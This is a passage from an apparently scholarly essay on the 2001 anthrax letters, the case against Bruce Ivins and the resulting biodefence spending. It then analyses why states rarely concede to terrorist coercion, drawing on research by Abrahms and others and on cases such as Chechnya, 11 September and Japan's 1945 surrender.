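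Sheela and the nurse who had run the laboratory pleaded guilty in 1986 and served less than three years in prison. Rajneesh, who denied knowing about the poisoning, pleaded guilty to immigration offences and left the country. Without him the commune soon broke up. If it had won the two seats, it would still have had to hold them through the same quarrel and search.

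## What the 2001 anthrax letters changed

In the autumn of 2001, while the United States was still reacting to the 11 September hijackings, somebody mailed anthrax to journalists and senators. Like the Rajneeshees, the sender never openly took responsibility, but in this case nobody stood trial. The letters killed five people, fewer than Aum's sarin killed in Matsumoto, and billions of dollars in new government spending followed.

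### Five deaths and no demand

The sender used a street mailbox opposite Princeton University in New Jersey. Two letters postmarked 18 September went to the NBC newsreader Tom Brokaw and to the *New York Post*. Two more, postmarked 9 October, went to Senate Majority Leader Tom Daschle, a Democrat, and to Senator Patrick Leahy. Another probably reached American Media, a publisher in Boca Raton, Florida, but nobody found the envelope. The main official account is the Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010).

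The sender dated all four notes September 11, 2001, and in each one wished death to America and Israel and praised Allah. In the notes mailed in September, the sender advised taking penicillin. In those mailed in October, the sender identified the powder as anthrax and asked, "Are you afraid?" Advice to take an antibiotic is odd in a letter meant to kill, so the sender may have cared more about frightening people than about how many died.

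The notes contained no demand that a government could meet. They included the phrase "Death to America" but did not mention any law, prisoner or troop deployment. The sender was also anonymous, so the government could not have bargained with them.

Twenty-two people developed anthrax, half of them by inhaling spores and half through the skin. The dead were a photo editor at American Media, two postal workers in Washington, a hospital employee in New York and a 94-year-old woman in Connecticut. None of the letters that investigators recovered was addressed to any of the five. About 10,000 other people took antibiotics as a precaution.

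Doctors at first mistook some of the skin infections for spider bites and other common complaints. The public learned of the danger on 4 October, when officials announced that the photo editor had anthrax. Investigators found contamination in 35 postal facilities and commercial mailrooms, and in seven of the 26 buildings they tested on Capitol Hill. The Postal Service closed its Brentwood sorting centre in Washington for 26 months and the one serving Trenton, New Jersey, for almost three and a half years.

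Estimates of the clean-up cost differ by a factor of three. The FBI put it at $1 billion, including $130 million for Brentwood, according to Government Executive's *After 9/11, anthrax attacks seemed too natural* (2011). Researchers at Concordia University estimated $320 million, according to Security Magazine's *White Powder Threats Continue to Today* (2012). Their figure covers searching 26 buildings for spores and decontaminating seven, and the FBI's may cover more.

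The Congressional Research Service (2002) reported that the Postal Service expected to lose $2 billion in revenue because people would send less mail after the anthrax letters. The Postal Service also expected to spend $1.2 billion on protective measures and $60 million on treating workers and testing and cleaning buildings.

### Biodefence before and after

The US government's 2001 fiscal year is a convenient baseline because it ended on 30 September, four days before officials announced the first anthrax case. The figures below come from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Federal Funding for Biological Weapons Prevention and Defense* (2007).

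| Financial year | Federal biodefence funding, without BioShield | Project BioShield |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | $1.3 billion | – |
| 2002 | $5.0 billion | – |
| 2003 | $5.6 billion | – |
| 2004 | $6.3 billion | $0.9 billion |
| 2005 | $7.0 billion | $2.5 billion |
| 2006 | $6.7 billion | – |
| 2007 | $6.2 billion | – |

Biodefense funding nearly quadrupled in a year and stayed high. The 2001 figure already includes $175 million for the Postal Service, presumably emergency money that officials assigned to that year afterwards. Most of the increase went to the health department. *HHS Biodefense Funding*, a government budget chart, shows that department's funding rising from $294 million in 2001 to $4.1 billion in 2005.

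Most funding labelled "biodefence" also served other purposes, however. Sell and Watson (2013), in *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014*, counted $78.8 billion of civilian biodefence funding from 2001 to 2014, including a budget request for the final year. Only $13.9 billion was for programmes with no other purpose. The rest also supported work such as infectious disease research and preparing hospitals for other disasters.

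Drug companies had little reason to develop treatments for diseases that hardly anyone catches, so Congress created a guaranteed buyer through Project BioShield. Under a July 2004 law, the health department could agree to buy a drug or vaccine that still needed up to ten years of development. Congress had already set aside $5.6 billion for ten years of purchases, but it later withdrew or diverted about $2.3 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Project BioShield Act*.

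The first BioShield contract, worth $879 million, was for 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine. The department cancelled it in 2006 because the company, VaxGen, had missed a contract deadline. The department spent $700 million on 29 million doses of the existing vaccine, and about the same amount on other anthrax treatments.

The armed forces began vaccinating troops against anthrax in 1998, but by June 2001 a shortage had restricted the vaccine to special units and researchers. The Food and Drug Administration approved new supplies within months of the letters, and the Pentagon resumed wider vaccination in 2002.

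The government also prepared for a smallpox attack, although the letters had not contained smallpox. In December 2002 President Bush ordered smallpox vaccination for troops likely to face an attack and asked health workers to volunteer for it. Officials hoped for about half a million volunteers but got about 40,000. BioShield later spent $1.1 billion on smallpox vaccine and an antiviral drug.

### More laboratories and tighter rules

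Developing vaccines and treatments required places to study the diseases safely. American laboratories that handle dangerous organisms work at one of four biosafety levels, and the top two are known as high containment. In 2007 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, counted 15 laboratories at the highest level, including at least one still being planned, up from five before the 2001 attacks. The level below had 1,362 registered laboratories in 2008, according to The Scientist.

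GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009) attributes the expansion of high-containment laboratories to the search for medical defences after the anthrax letters. Different agencies funded laboratories from their own budgets, and GAO found no assessment of how many the country needed or of their combined risk.

Congress also tightened the rules on who could hold dangerous organisms. A 1996 law had regulated transfers of listed pathogens between laboratories, but a laboratory that held them without transferring them did not have to register. The Patriot Act of October 2001 barred certain people, including felons, from possessing listed pathogens. A June 2002 law required laboratories to register the ones they held and required the FBI to check everyone with access to them.

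Some institutions added personnel reliability programmes, which assess whether staff are fit to work with dangerous biological agents. GAO found that nobody had evaluated whether these programmes worked. If the FBI is right that a government scientist sent the letters, the danger came from a trusted insider. The laboratory boom gave many more people that kind of access, while the reliability programmes were meant to restrict it to suitable staff.

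### The letters and the case for war in Iraq

Suspicion of Iraq began almost at once. In late October 2001, ABC News reported that the powder contained an additive associated with Iraq's weapons programme. The White House denied the report, and the FBI later found no such additive in laboratory tests.

The letters became part of the public argument for invading Iraq. On 5 February 2003 the secretary of state, Colin Powell, held up a small vial at the United Nations Security Council and recalled that less than a teaspoon of anthrax had shut down the Senate in 2001. He then said that Iraq might have made thousands of litres. He used the letters to make an abstract danger easy to picture, but didn't accuse Iraq of sending them.

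The letters helped to illustrate the argument for invading Iraq, but nothing shows that the argument depended on them, and it is hard to say whether they persuaded anyone who would otherwise have opposed the war. Iraq had admitted in the 1990s to making anthrax, so its programme would have come up even without the letters. The Bush administration also made claims about nuclear and chemical weapons and about links with terrorists. The invasion began in March 2003, and American inspectors found no stocks of biological weapons.

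### How much 11 September would have done alone

The first anthrax letters were postmarked one week after the hijackings, and the same people reacted to both attacks. *Funding and Organization of US Federal Health Security Programs* (Watson and Watson, 2017) credits the two attacks together with the growth of health security programmes. *Emerging Infectious Diseases*, a ten-year review from the government's infectious disease institute, credits them both with the growth of research and with 11 new national and regional laboratories. *Anthrax revisited* credits the letters with BioShield. These are informed judgements about cause, but none of the three papers compares what happened with what would have happened without the letters.

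Some of the growth began before the letters. Federal preparedness spending was rising before the 2002 financial year, according to *Giants on Clay Feet*, a history of public health laboratories. The laboratory expansion began in the 1990s and accelerated after the letters, according to GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2013). The hijackings also made people fear germs and poisons before anyone knew about the letters. In late September 2001 the government temporarily grounded crop-dusting aircraft because it thought terrorists might use them.

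The budget figures give a rough lower and upper limit on how much the letters increased spending. The lower limit is the roughly $1.3 billion in biodefence money for the Postal Service from 2001 to 2008, because the September 11 hijackings alone would hardly have led Congress to pay for safer mail. The upper limit is about $39 billion, which assumes that without the letters all other biodefence funding would have stayed at its 2001 level of $1.15 billion a year. The eight-year total, including the sum requested for 2008, was $48.3 billion.

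The letters therefore account for between $1.3 billion and $39 billion of the biodefence budget. The upper figure is certainly too high, since it includes all the spending that the earlier trend and the hijackings would have produced anyway. The range is too wide to be much use as an estimate, but it shows how little one can infer about the letters' effect from the totals alone.

What the government bought is more informative:

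| Change | Likely role of the letters |
|---|---|
| Postal closures, clean-up and mail protection | The whole cause |
| Faster approval and larger purchases of anthrax vaccine | Probably the main cause |
| New high-containment laboratories | A large part, on top of an existing trend |
| Rules on possessing pathogens | A large part, though the hijackings also made Congress readier to act |
| Smallpox vaccination | A smaller part, alongside fears about Iraq and other states |
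| War with Iraq | A supporting example |

The choice of targets may also have mattered. Aum gassed commuters, whereas these letters reached a Senate office and two news organisations, so the people who set budgets and decide what is news felt personally at risk. Congressional staff, most of them white, also got help sooner. Government Executive reports that they received weeks of antibiotics while the mostly black postal workers at Brentwood, two of whom died, did not.

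### The case against Bruce Ivins

The FBI and postal inspectors investigated for seven years, interviewed more than 10,000 witnesses and considered over 1,000 possible suspects. For a time they focused on Steven Hatfill, a former researcher at the army's infectious disease institute in Frederick, Maryland. They later cleared him, and in 2008 the government settled with him for about $5.8 million.

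By then they suspected Bruce Ivins, an anthrax vaccine researcher at the same institute. Genetic tests developed for the case had linked the letters to a flask of spores in his care, but they could not show who had used it. The Department of Justice counted 131 people with access to secure laboratories in one of the institute's buildings and 246 in another, with some overlap. Ivins had also sent samples from the flask to other laboratories. The case against him therefore depended on ruling out everyone else and on evidence about his behaviour.

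Ivins had worked alone in the laboratory late at night before each mailing and could not give investigators a convincing reason. The envelopes had printing flaws that matched a batch sold at post offices in the area, including one near his home. He often drove long distances to mail packages under false names. The mailbox in Princeton stood outside an office used by a sorority he had been obsessed with for decades. Prosecutors also say he gave investigators misleading samples, threw away a book about codes after a search of his house, and avoided plainly denying involvement when an acquaintance asked about the letters.

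The physical evidence was weaker. Investigators found no fingerprints on the letters, and fibres from the envelopes matched nothing they collected in their searches. They could not identify the photocopier used for the letters. Prosecutors were preparing to seek an indictment when Ivins killed himself in July 2008, so the evidence was never tested at trial. The Justice Department closed the case in February 2010, stating that he had acted alone.

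The FBI had asked independent scientists to review its methods. The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) concluded that science alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. The genetic results were consistent with the flask being the source, but the link was weaker than the Justice Department had claimed. Some of the shared mutations might have arisen independently, and investigators had not properly examined that possibility.

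The reviewers also found no scientific basis for estimating how much skill or time the sender needed. That weakens the argument that only a handful of specialists, Ivins among them, could have done it. They called for a closer look at samples from an overseas site where a terrorist group had allegedly worked on anthrax. Some tests of those samples had found traces of DNA from the strain used in the letters, but the results were inconsistent and nobody had grown live bacteria from the samples.

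GAO's *Anthrax* (2014) found the genetic tests generally sound but identified gaps in how the FBI had used them. One of the FBI's four contractors had skipped a step in checking its test. The FBI had also lacked strict controls when it collected comparison samples from laboratories, and it had not measured the uncertainty in its results, so nobody can say how likely a false match was.

Both reviews examined only the science and took no position on who sent the letters, so neither cleared Ivins. The FBI replied that it had never relied on science alone, according to *2001 anthrax attacks*, an archived encyclopedia article. That is a fair answer, but it means the case depends more on circumstantial evidence. Ivins remains the most likely known sender, though the years investigators spent on Hatfill show that such evidence can seem persuasive even when it points to the wrong man.

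### The vaccine motive

If Ivins did send the letters, he may have got something he wanted. By the summer of 2001, the anthrax vaccine he was helping to support had repeatedly failed a potency test, and in early September he wrote that his institute was down to its last approved batch. Without vaccination, he and his colleagues could not enter the secure laboratories. Critics also blamed the vaccine for illnesses among veterans of the 1991 Gulf War. His managers were considering moving him to research on another disease, and he protested that he was an anthrax researcher.

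The letters made anthrax a national emergency. In the Justice Department's account, the FDA then rushed its approval of the vaccine, even though the vaccine did not meet the original standard of strength. Ivins later received the Defense Department's highest civilian honour, though prosecutors accept that he could hardly have expected it. The new vaccine he had been working on also received funding after the letters. According to Sell and Watson, the National Institutes of Health, the main federal funder of medical research, spent $240 million on expanding the vaccine's production before BioShield signed the contract with VaxGen.

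This would be a small political success, and it would not require the bargaining that coercion does. The government wanted protection from what it took to be a foreign enemy, and the sender happened to work on that protection, so the government would not have been yielding to a threat. Like the Rajneeshees' plan for the election, this plan could succeed only while whoever was behind it stayed hidden. It also resembles provocation, except that the sender would have wanted the government to spend money rather than retaliate brutally.

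Ivins's emails show that he feared for the vaccine before the letters went out, so prosecutors did not have to infer his concern from the benefit he later received. But this concern does not establish that he sent the letters to save the vaccine, and the Justice Department's published case quotes no statement in which he connected the two. Prosecutors also describe serious mental illness, loneliness and old grudges, any of which might have mattered more.

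The letters count as a success of this kind only if Ivins sent them, he did so mainly to save the vaccine, and the vaccine would have stayed in trouble without them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the first condition has an 80 percent chance of being true, the second a 50 percent chance if the first is true, and the third a 60 percent chance. The chance that all three are true is then 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 24 percent. The third condition is especially uncertain, because the Pentagon already wanted the vaccine and the hijackings alone might have sped up its approval.

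### Causing change and steering it

The letters seem to have changed policy without giving anyone control over it. If the sender meant the slogans, the outcome was close to the opposite of what the sender wanted. The United States remained Israel's ally, fought two wars in Muslim countries and became better prepared for another anthrax attack.

Another reading is that the sender, who asked "Are you afraid?", wanted to frighten Americans and make them spend heavily on protection, and succeeded. This may be true, but the same reasoning could make almost any attack count as a success, because governments nearly always react and one can always suppose that the attacker wanted the reaction. Supporting this reading requires evidence of the sender's aims that is independent of the results. Ivins's emails provide some evidence of this kind for the vaccine theory, but there is none for the theory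 that the sender wanted a vast biodefence budget.

If the case is treated as unsolved, the sender's aim is unknown, and a study that grades attacks by their aims would have to leave it out. Excluding it is right when calculating a success rate, but the case can still support conclusions about power, because some of what happened does not depend on who sent the letters. Nobody used them to win office or territory, and no sender could have openly used them to demand anything more.

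Without the 2001 anthrax letters, the sorting centres would clearly not have closed, and much of the vaccine money would probably not have been spent. But the attacker had little ability to steer these changes, since someone with a different aim would have got much the same result.

Suppose that either a scientist who wanted to save a vaccine or an Islamist who wanted American troops out of Saudi Arabia had posted the same letters. The government would have responded to either sender with antibiotics, vaccines, laboratories and a manhunt. This would have given the scientist what he wanted, because a government frightened of anthrax buys vaccine anyway, but it would not have removed any troops from Saudi Arabia.

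An attacker who can't bargain can therefore still achieve an aim by predicting how the target will react. But this works only for aims that the reaction itself serves, such as more spending on defence or more hostility towards whoever gets the blame. It is also risky, because the sender can't correct the reaction once it has begun. Ivins, if he was the sender, could not have kept Congress from tightening the rules on people who worked with anthrax, or saved the VaxGen contract. He also could not have stopped the FBI from developing the genetic tests that led it to his flask.

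## Why attacked states rarely concede

The sender of the anthrax letters made no demands, so the government had none to refuse. But groups that claim responsibility for their attacks and state a demand usually fail too. The earlier inequality, *H*(*p* − *q*) > *C*, compares the threatened harm, *H*, with what the target would lose by conceding, *C*. The harm occurs with probability *p* if the target refuses and *q* if it complies.

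An attack makes further attacks seem more likely if the state refuses to concede. But it can also make them seem more likely even if the state does concede, by persuading it that the group wants to destroy it or can't control its own members. And it can make conceding more harmful, by enraging voters or making a concession seem likely to encourage other groups.

### Reading aims from damage

Abrahms explains most refusals with correspondent inference theory, which the social psychologist Edward Jones developed in the 1960s and 1970s to describe how people infer someone's goals from their actions. In Jones's example, a boy sees his mother close a door, notices that the room is quieter, and concludes that she wanted quiet. He infers her purpose from the effect of her action, but she may only have wanted to stop a draught.

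Jones said an action has high correspondence when observers infer the motive directly from its effects, and low correspondence when they think the effects were unintended or that circumstances forced the person to act.

Abrahms argues that the public sees the immediate effects of attacks on civilians, which are deaths, fear, economic loss and tighter security laws, and concludes that the attackers wanted them for their own sake. A group that only wants troops out of a province then seems to want to destroy the whole country, so bargaining with it looks pointless.

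News coverage may encourage this. Abrahms's general-audience article *Why Terrorists Are Misunderstood* (ProSocial World, 2023) cites a 1980s study of how an American and a British newspaper covered 158 terrorist incidents. Less than 10 percent of the coverage dealt with the attackers' grievances, even superficially.

### The Russian apartment bombings and 11 September

Abrahms's first test is Russia's change of mind about Chechnya, a republic in the Caucasus that declared independence in 1991. Russia invaded in 1994 and fought Chechen guerrillas for twenty months. About 70 percent of Russians opposed that war, and most saw it as a fight over territory. In August 1996 Russia signed an agreement that gave Chechnya de facto independence.

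In September 1999, bombs destroyed two apartment buildings in Moscow and damaged a third in the southern city of Volgodonsk, killing 229 people by Abrahms's count. The government blamed Chechens. In later polls, only 15 percent of Russians thought the Chechens were fighting for independence, while almost twice as many named aims such as killing Russians or bringing Russia to its knees. During the first Chechen war, Russians had preferred an independent Chechnya to more fighting by two to one. After the bombings, they preferred fighting by the same margin.

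A poll from November 2002 fits the inequality closely. It found that 71 percent of Russians supported trading land for peace, but most did not trust the Chechens to keep such a bargain. The most common reason they gave was terrorism. They could accept the concession (*C*) but thought the risk of a broken bargain (*q*) was too high. Chechen gunmen had seized a Moscow theatre and hundreds of hostages only a month earlier, so the answers may have had little to do with the apartment bombings.

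Other events could explain the change in 1999. That August, a force led by the Chechen commander Shamil Basayev had invaded Dagestan, a neighbouring part of Russia, which made it harder to believe that the Chechens wanted only their own republic.

It is also uncertain who planted the bombs. A Russian court jailed two men for life in 2004, neither of them Chechen. Critics of the government suspect its own security service, partly because of an incident in the city of Ryazan in September 1999. Residents found sacks and a detonator in a basement, and the service said it had put them there as an exercise.

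Abrahms acknowledges the dispute but thinks it doesn't matter to his argument, since fewer than 10 percent of Russians believed the theory about the security service. He is right about public opinion, but Chechen leaders denied responsibility, so the bombs came with no demand from them. The case shows how people judge a suspected enemy after an unclaimed attack. It is weaker evidence of how they judge a group that claims an attack and makes a limited demand.

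The attacks of 11 September 2001 fit that description better, because al-Qaeda had published its demands in advance. Osama bin Laden wanted American troops out of Saudi Arabia and the rest of the Persian Gulf, and an end to American support for Israel and several Muslim governments. He denied that he was attacking American values, but President George W. Bush said that the enemy "hates not our policies, but our existence". When Americans became afraid to fly, Bush said that the terrorists wanted to stop them flying. He drew the same kind of conclusion about the anthrax letters, although nobody had identified the sender.

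In one poll after the September 11 attacks, only 15 percent of Americans accepted that their country's foreign policy was partly the reason for them. Bin Laden had asked the United States to withdraw its forces from the Gulf, but it then increased them about fifteenfold.

Even so, the case can't show that the misreading caused the refusal. Abrahms accepts that the United States would never have fully met al-Qaeda's demands, because the Gulf was too important to give up. A very high *C* would have produced the same refusal even if Americans had understood bin Laden perfectly. His more modest claim is that a public that took the grievances seriously would probably not have chosen policies that made them worse.

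His third case has better evidence about individuals. The first Palestinian uprising, which began in 1987, was mostly non-violent, but 66 percent of Israelis polled in 1990 thought it was directed against Israel's existence. Those who considered Palestinian methods mainly violent were more likely to hold this view, whatever their political party. But people who already feared for Israel's existence may have noticed the violence more, which would also explain the link.

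### Experiments on the theory

An experiment avoids that problem because the researcher decides who reads about which tactics. Abrahms ran one on a national sample of American adults and published it in 2013. Young describes the design in *Extreme Ideas and Extreme Tactics?*. All participants read about a group that had captured American hostages and promised to lay down its weapons if some of its members were released from prison. The group left the hostages unharmed in one version and killed them in the other.

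Respondents who read about killings were 20 percent more likely to give the group's aims the most extreme rating on a seven-point scale, and 23 percent more likely to think it would keep its weapons after getting what it wanted. In his own summary in ProSocial World, Abrahms describes the demand as a small payment instead of a prisoner release, but the comparison is the same.

The second result bears directly on *q*, but its effect depends on whether "23 percent" is a proportion or a number of percentage points. In the earlier invented example, with *H* = 100, *p* = 0.6 and *q* = 0.2, the left side was 40 and the target gave up something worth 30. Raising *q* by 23 percent makes it about 0.25 and reduces the left side to 35, so the target still yields. Raising it by 23 percentage points makes it 0.43 and reduces the left side to 17, so the target refuses. Shares of respondents are not a government's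 probabilities, but if the figure is a proportion, the effect would only change close decisions.

Young objects that this was a single experiment on Americans, whose views of terrorism after 2001 may be unusual. He also thinks many groups that use terrorism do have extreme aims, in which case the public is not mistaken. In *Extremism and Terrorism*, Joyce and Fortna warn that this argument easily becomes circular, since people often call a group extremist because of its tactics. Joyce and Fortna instead measure extremism by how far a group's goals are from the status quo.

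A government may infer from a massacre that the attackers want to destroy the country. Whether that inference is sound depends on whether groups with that aim are more likely than others to commit massacres. Suppose the government initially thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a group wants to destroy the country and a 70 percent chance that it wants only a province. If 60 percent of groups of the first kind would commit a certain massacre, but only 10 percent of the second kind would, the government would be right to raise its 30 percent estimate to (0.3 × 0.6) ÷ (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1), or 72 percent, after the massacre. If both kinds were equally likely to commit it, the estimate should stay at 30 percent.

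The best available evidence suggests that the public is often wrong to infer extreme goals from extreme violence in ordinary terrorism. *Do the Means Match the Ends?*, a study of 69,540 attacks by 600 organisations, finds that groups with limited goals are more likely than those with extreme goals to attack civilians with conventional weapons. They seem to be trying to wear a government down until it concedes. That result doesn't extend to nerve gas or anthrax. Aum, for example, was a sect that expected a final war, so the public would have some reason to fear the worst of such an attacker.

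A group might try to correct the impression by explaining itself. In two experiments reported in *Bombing versus negotiating*, Pronin, Kennedy and Butsch (2006) found that describing terrorists as rational or biased changed which responses readers favoured, so a reputation for clear thinking may help. But *Understanding the Motives for Terrorism*, a repeat of an earlier experiment with 188 participants, found no convincing evidence that knowing the attackers' motives reduces the threat people perceive.

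### Promises that a group cannot guarantee

Even a government that understands a group's aims may doubt the group's promise to stop its attacks. Nearly every state has renounced chemical and biological weapons, and most armed groups have never used them. A group that releases nerve gas among commuters has broken one of the few rules that enemies usually share, so the government has less reason to expect it to keep a private agreement.

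A group that uses violence may still keep its promises. Cebul and colleagues criticise Abrahms for implying that anything that makes a group's threats more believable must make its promises less believable. In their experiment on an imaginary crisis with China, a record of restraint made respondents about 13 percent less willing to resist, without making China's threat less believable. A terrorist group could in principle build such a record by keeping ceasefires, but that takes years and several bargains.

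The leaders must also be able to control everyone who has the weapon. Abrahms (2015), in *Why Groups Use Terrorism*, reports that militant groups attack civilians more often when they are decentralised, when drone strikes have weakened their leadership, or when members operate far from their leaders. A government whose civilians are attacked therefore has some reason to suspect that the group's leaders do not control its members.

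This problem is worse for mass-casualty weapons because a single dissenter with one container could break the agreement. Suppose a leader is 90 percent likely to be sincere and each of five separate cells is 90 percent likely to obey. The chance that the promise holds is then 0.9⁶, or about 53 percent, so *q* is about 47 percent even though everyone involved is fairly reliable.

States also struggle to make their assurances credible. Libya agreed to give up its nuclear programme in 2003, after its ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, had repeatedly sought promises that the United States would not try to overthrow him. In 2011 the United States joined a military intervention against him, arguably breaking those promises, as Cebul and colleagues note. Any government that now considers disarming under pressure knows that Gaddafi was overthrown despite his agreement.

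### Encouraging the next challenger

A government that yields also has to consider whether other groups watching will challenge it. If it would lose 30 by releasing a province and would probably lose another 25 to further challenges, *C* is 55.

The best evidence that states refuse concessions to deter future demands comes from separatist conflicts. In *Building Reputation* (2006), Barbara Walter found that governments were less likely to accommodate a self-determination movement when their country contained many other ethnic groups that might follow its example. In disputes between states, Sechser argues that weak countries sometimes fight strong ones they can't beat, to discourage further threats.

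Cebul and colleagues explain the same behaviour more simply. They argue that the target refuses because it expects the strong country to make more demands even if the target gives in now. On that view, much of what looks like concern for reputation is really this expectation. The two explanations are hard to separate when there is only one challenger, but Walter's result concerns other groups, so distrust of the first challenger can't fully explain it.

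Conceding to a group with nerve gas would set an unusually dangerous precedent, because every other group would learn which weapon to get. But a government can hide or disguise a small concession, and African governments in Thomas's data often offered talks after attacks, so concern about precedent does not rule out every bargain.

### How much attacks anger voters

Elected leaders may also refuse because they would lose their jobs if they conceded. *How Terrorism Does (and Does Not) Affect Citizens' Political Attitudes* (Godefroidt, 2023) provides the broadest evidence on how attacks change public opinion, combining about 325 studies covering more than 400,000 people between 1985 and 2020. Terrorism is associated with more hostility towards outsiders, more conservative views and more support for the country's leaders. Godefroidt describes the average effect as small but statistically significant.

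The effects also varied widely. They were stronger in studies of Islamist violence, in studies from the United States and Israel, and in studies that surveyed people only once. Surveying people only once makes it harder to separate the effect of an attack from differences that already existed, so the true average may be even smaller than the combined figure.

Better-designed studies still find that attacks harden public attitudes somewhat. Germann, Godefroidt and Mendez (2022), in *Islamist Terrorism Continues to Affect Political Attitudes*, used opinions collected by a British website that helps voters compare parties. Thousands of people were answering its questions every day when attackers struck London Bridge in 2017 and 2019. Support for restrictive security policies rose after both attacks.

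The increase in support for leaders is less dependable. Naegel, Nivette and Czymara (2024), in *Do jihadist terrorist attacks cause changes in institutional trust?*, found that much of the European evidence for it came from unusual cases, such as the 2015 attack on the French magazine *Charlie Hebdo*.

Small shifts in public opinion can't explain why governments so consistently refuse to concede. They could matter to a cabinet with a narrow majority, but a leader who had other reasons to concede would not usually find that an attack had turned the whole country against it. Most of the attacks behind these shifts killed few people compared with a mass-casualty weapon, so the average shift may understate the anger that thousands of deaths would cause.

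### What nuclear threats have achieved

Evidence from terrorism suggests that threatening greater harm does not overcome these obstacles, at least within the range of harm that the evidence covers. The abstract of Abrahms's 2013 paper, reprinted in Schneier's *Cognitive Biases About Violence as a Negotiating Tactic* (2013), reports that governments become less likely to comply as civilian deaths rise.

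The imaginary crisis with China supports the opposite conclusion. Chinese military superiority raised belief in the threat by about 0.4 of a point on a five-point scale and lowered belief in the assurance by only about 0.2. On balance, respondents became slightly more willing to give way. Cebul and colleagues warn that this balance could reverse if the target already believes the threat, because extra power would then add little to that belief. A government already believes the threat when an attack has just killed thousands of its people.

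Even nuclear weapons do not appear to help states win concessions through threats. In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013), Sechser and Fuhrmann examined about 200 threats that states made between 1918 and 2001 to force others to change their behaviour. Threats succeeded about a fifth of the time when the state making them had nuclear weapons, and about a third of the time when it did not. After controlling for other differences, Sechser and Fuhrmann found no sign that nuclear weapons helped. They argue that nuclear weapons are of little use for seizing territory, and that using them would harm the threatening state so much that targets don't believe the threat.

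Other researchers disagree. *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (Matthew Kroenig, 2013) found that in 20 crises where both sides had nuclear weapons, the side with more of them achieved its basic aims more than half the time, compared with about one time in six for the side with fewer. *Winning with the Bomb* (Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal, 2009) found that nuclear states also tended to prevail over opponents without nuclear weapons.

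Much of the disagreement comes from how the studies define winning. Kroenig looked at who won each crisis, and a state can win by preventing a change, which is deterrence. Sechser and Fuhrmann counted only demands for a change, which is compellence. Kroenig's data also split each crisis into pairs of countries, so his 52 observations contain much less independent information than 52 separate crises would. Sechser and Fuhrmann's evidence is more relevant to terrorist groups, because those groups attempt compellence.

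The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 shows why single cases rarely settle the dispute. The Soviet Union removed its missiles from Cuba when the United States had far more nuclear weapons. But the United States also had stronger conventional forces in the Caribbean. It publicly promised not to invade Cuba, which lowered *q*, and secretly agreed to withdraw its missiles from Turkey, which lowered *C*.

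Nuclear states usually fail to coerce others because nobody expects them to destroy a country over a minor demand, so the perceived chance of attack if the target refuses (*p*) is low. This applies less to a group that has already gassed a city. Its threats fail mainly because the target sees a high chance that the group will attack again even if the target concedes (*q*).

### Bombing civilians and the surrender of Japan

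States have often bombed enemy civilians to force concessions. In *Bombing to Win* (1996), Pape examined 33 air campaigns and concluded that killing civilians rarely, if ever, made a government give way. He found that air power worked when it convinced the enemy that its army could not hold what the two sides were fighting over, a strategy he called denial. Allied bombing killed hundreds of thousands of German civilians in the Second World War, but Germany fought on until enemy armies had occupied most of the country.

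Michael Horowitz and Dan Reiter reached a similar result in their statistical study *When Does Aerial Bombing Work?* (2001). Coercion was more likely to succeed when the target's military was vulnerable, but not when its civilians were. A terrorist group with chemical or biological weapons can usually harm civilians but can't defeat an army, so it has to rely on the kind of coercion that seems to work badly.

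Japan in 1945 is the most important possible exception. The United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August, and Japan accepted the Allies' terms on 14 August. But the Soviet Union had declared war on 8 August and invaded Japanese-held Manchuria hours before the second bomb fell. The historian Sadao Asada argues that the shock of the bombs gave Japan's peace faction the chance to prevail. Tsuyoshi Hasegawa, in *Racing the Enemy* (2005), gives more weight to the Soviet attack, which ended Japan's hope that Moscow would mediate. Pape also points to Japan's military weakness, noting that Japan had held out while fire-bombing burned most of its large cities. The shocks came so close together that historians can't use the dates alone to separate their effects.

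Even if the atomic bombs were decisive in Japan's surrender, the United States had other advantages. Japan knew who was attacking and what they wanted. It had no effective navy left and faced invasion, and the Allies had armies ready to occupy the country. The Allies had also promised in July not to enslave the Japanese or destroy them as a nation, and their reply on 11 August implied that the emperor could remain under Allied authority. The case suggests that mass destruction can help force a surrender when all these conditions hold, but it doesn't show that mass destruction would work without them.

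### When refusal means ruin

The inequality shows which obstacles shrink as the threat grows. Dividing both sides by *H* gives

*p* − *q* > *C* ÷ *H*.

Suppose a concession would do 50 units of harm, including 20 from angering voters and encouraging other groups. If the threatened attack would do 100 units of harm, conceding is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk of attack by more than 50 percentage points, or more than 30 without those two effects. If the attack would do 10,000 units of harm, the thresholds fall to 0.5 and 0.3 points. Voters' anger and the government's reputation then hardly affect the decision, because votes and a reputation for toughness matter little if the country is about to be destroyed.

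A target facing ruin can accept a much weaker promise, but it must still believe that complying will lower the risk at least a little. Enormous destruction makes that harder to believe, because it suggests more strongly that the attacker wants everyone dead.

The target may also stand to lose more by conceding, because it has to count everything that later demands might take, along with any defences it surrenders at the start.

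A threatened state can also strike first instead of conceding or waiting to be attacked, and the prospect of ruin gives it more reason to take that risk. If it knows where the terrorists' laboratory is, it will accept heavy losses in a raid to avoid losing its cities.

This suggests that an attacker with a limited aim would do better to show that it has the weapon without killing anyone. Chechen fighters tried something like this in November 1995, when Basayev directed a television crew to a package of radioactive caesium that his men had buried in a Moscow park. The package injured nobody, and Russia made no known concession in response. Russia signed the August 1996 agreement only after Chechen guerrillas had recaptured their capital, Grozny.

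## Disputed cases in which attacks seemed to change policy

Governments usually refuse to concede after an attack, but a few soon did something their attackers wanted, and people still argue about whether the attack was the reason. Judging these cases depends on what the attackers had demanded, what the government would probably have done anyway, and whether the change lasted.

### The multinational force in Beirut

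American, French and Italian troops returned to Beirut in September 1982, after a Lebanese militia allied with Israel massacred Palestinian civilians in the city. The troops' job was to help the Lebanese government regain control of its capital. But that government was one side in a civil war, and by September 1983 American warships were shelling its opponents.

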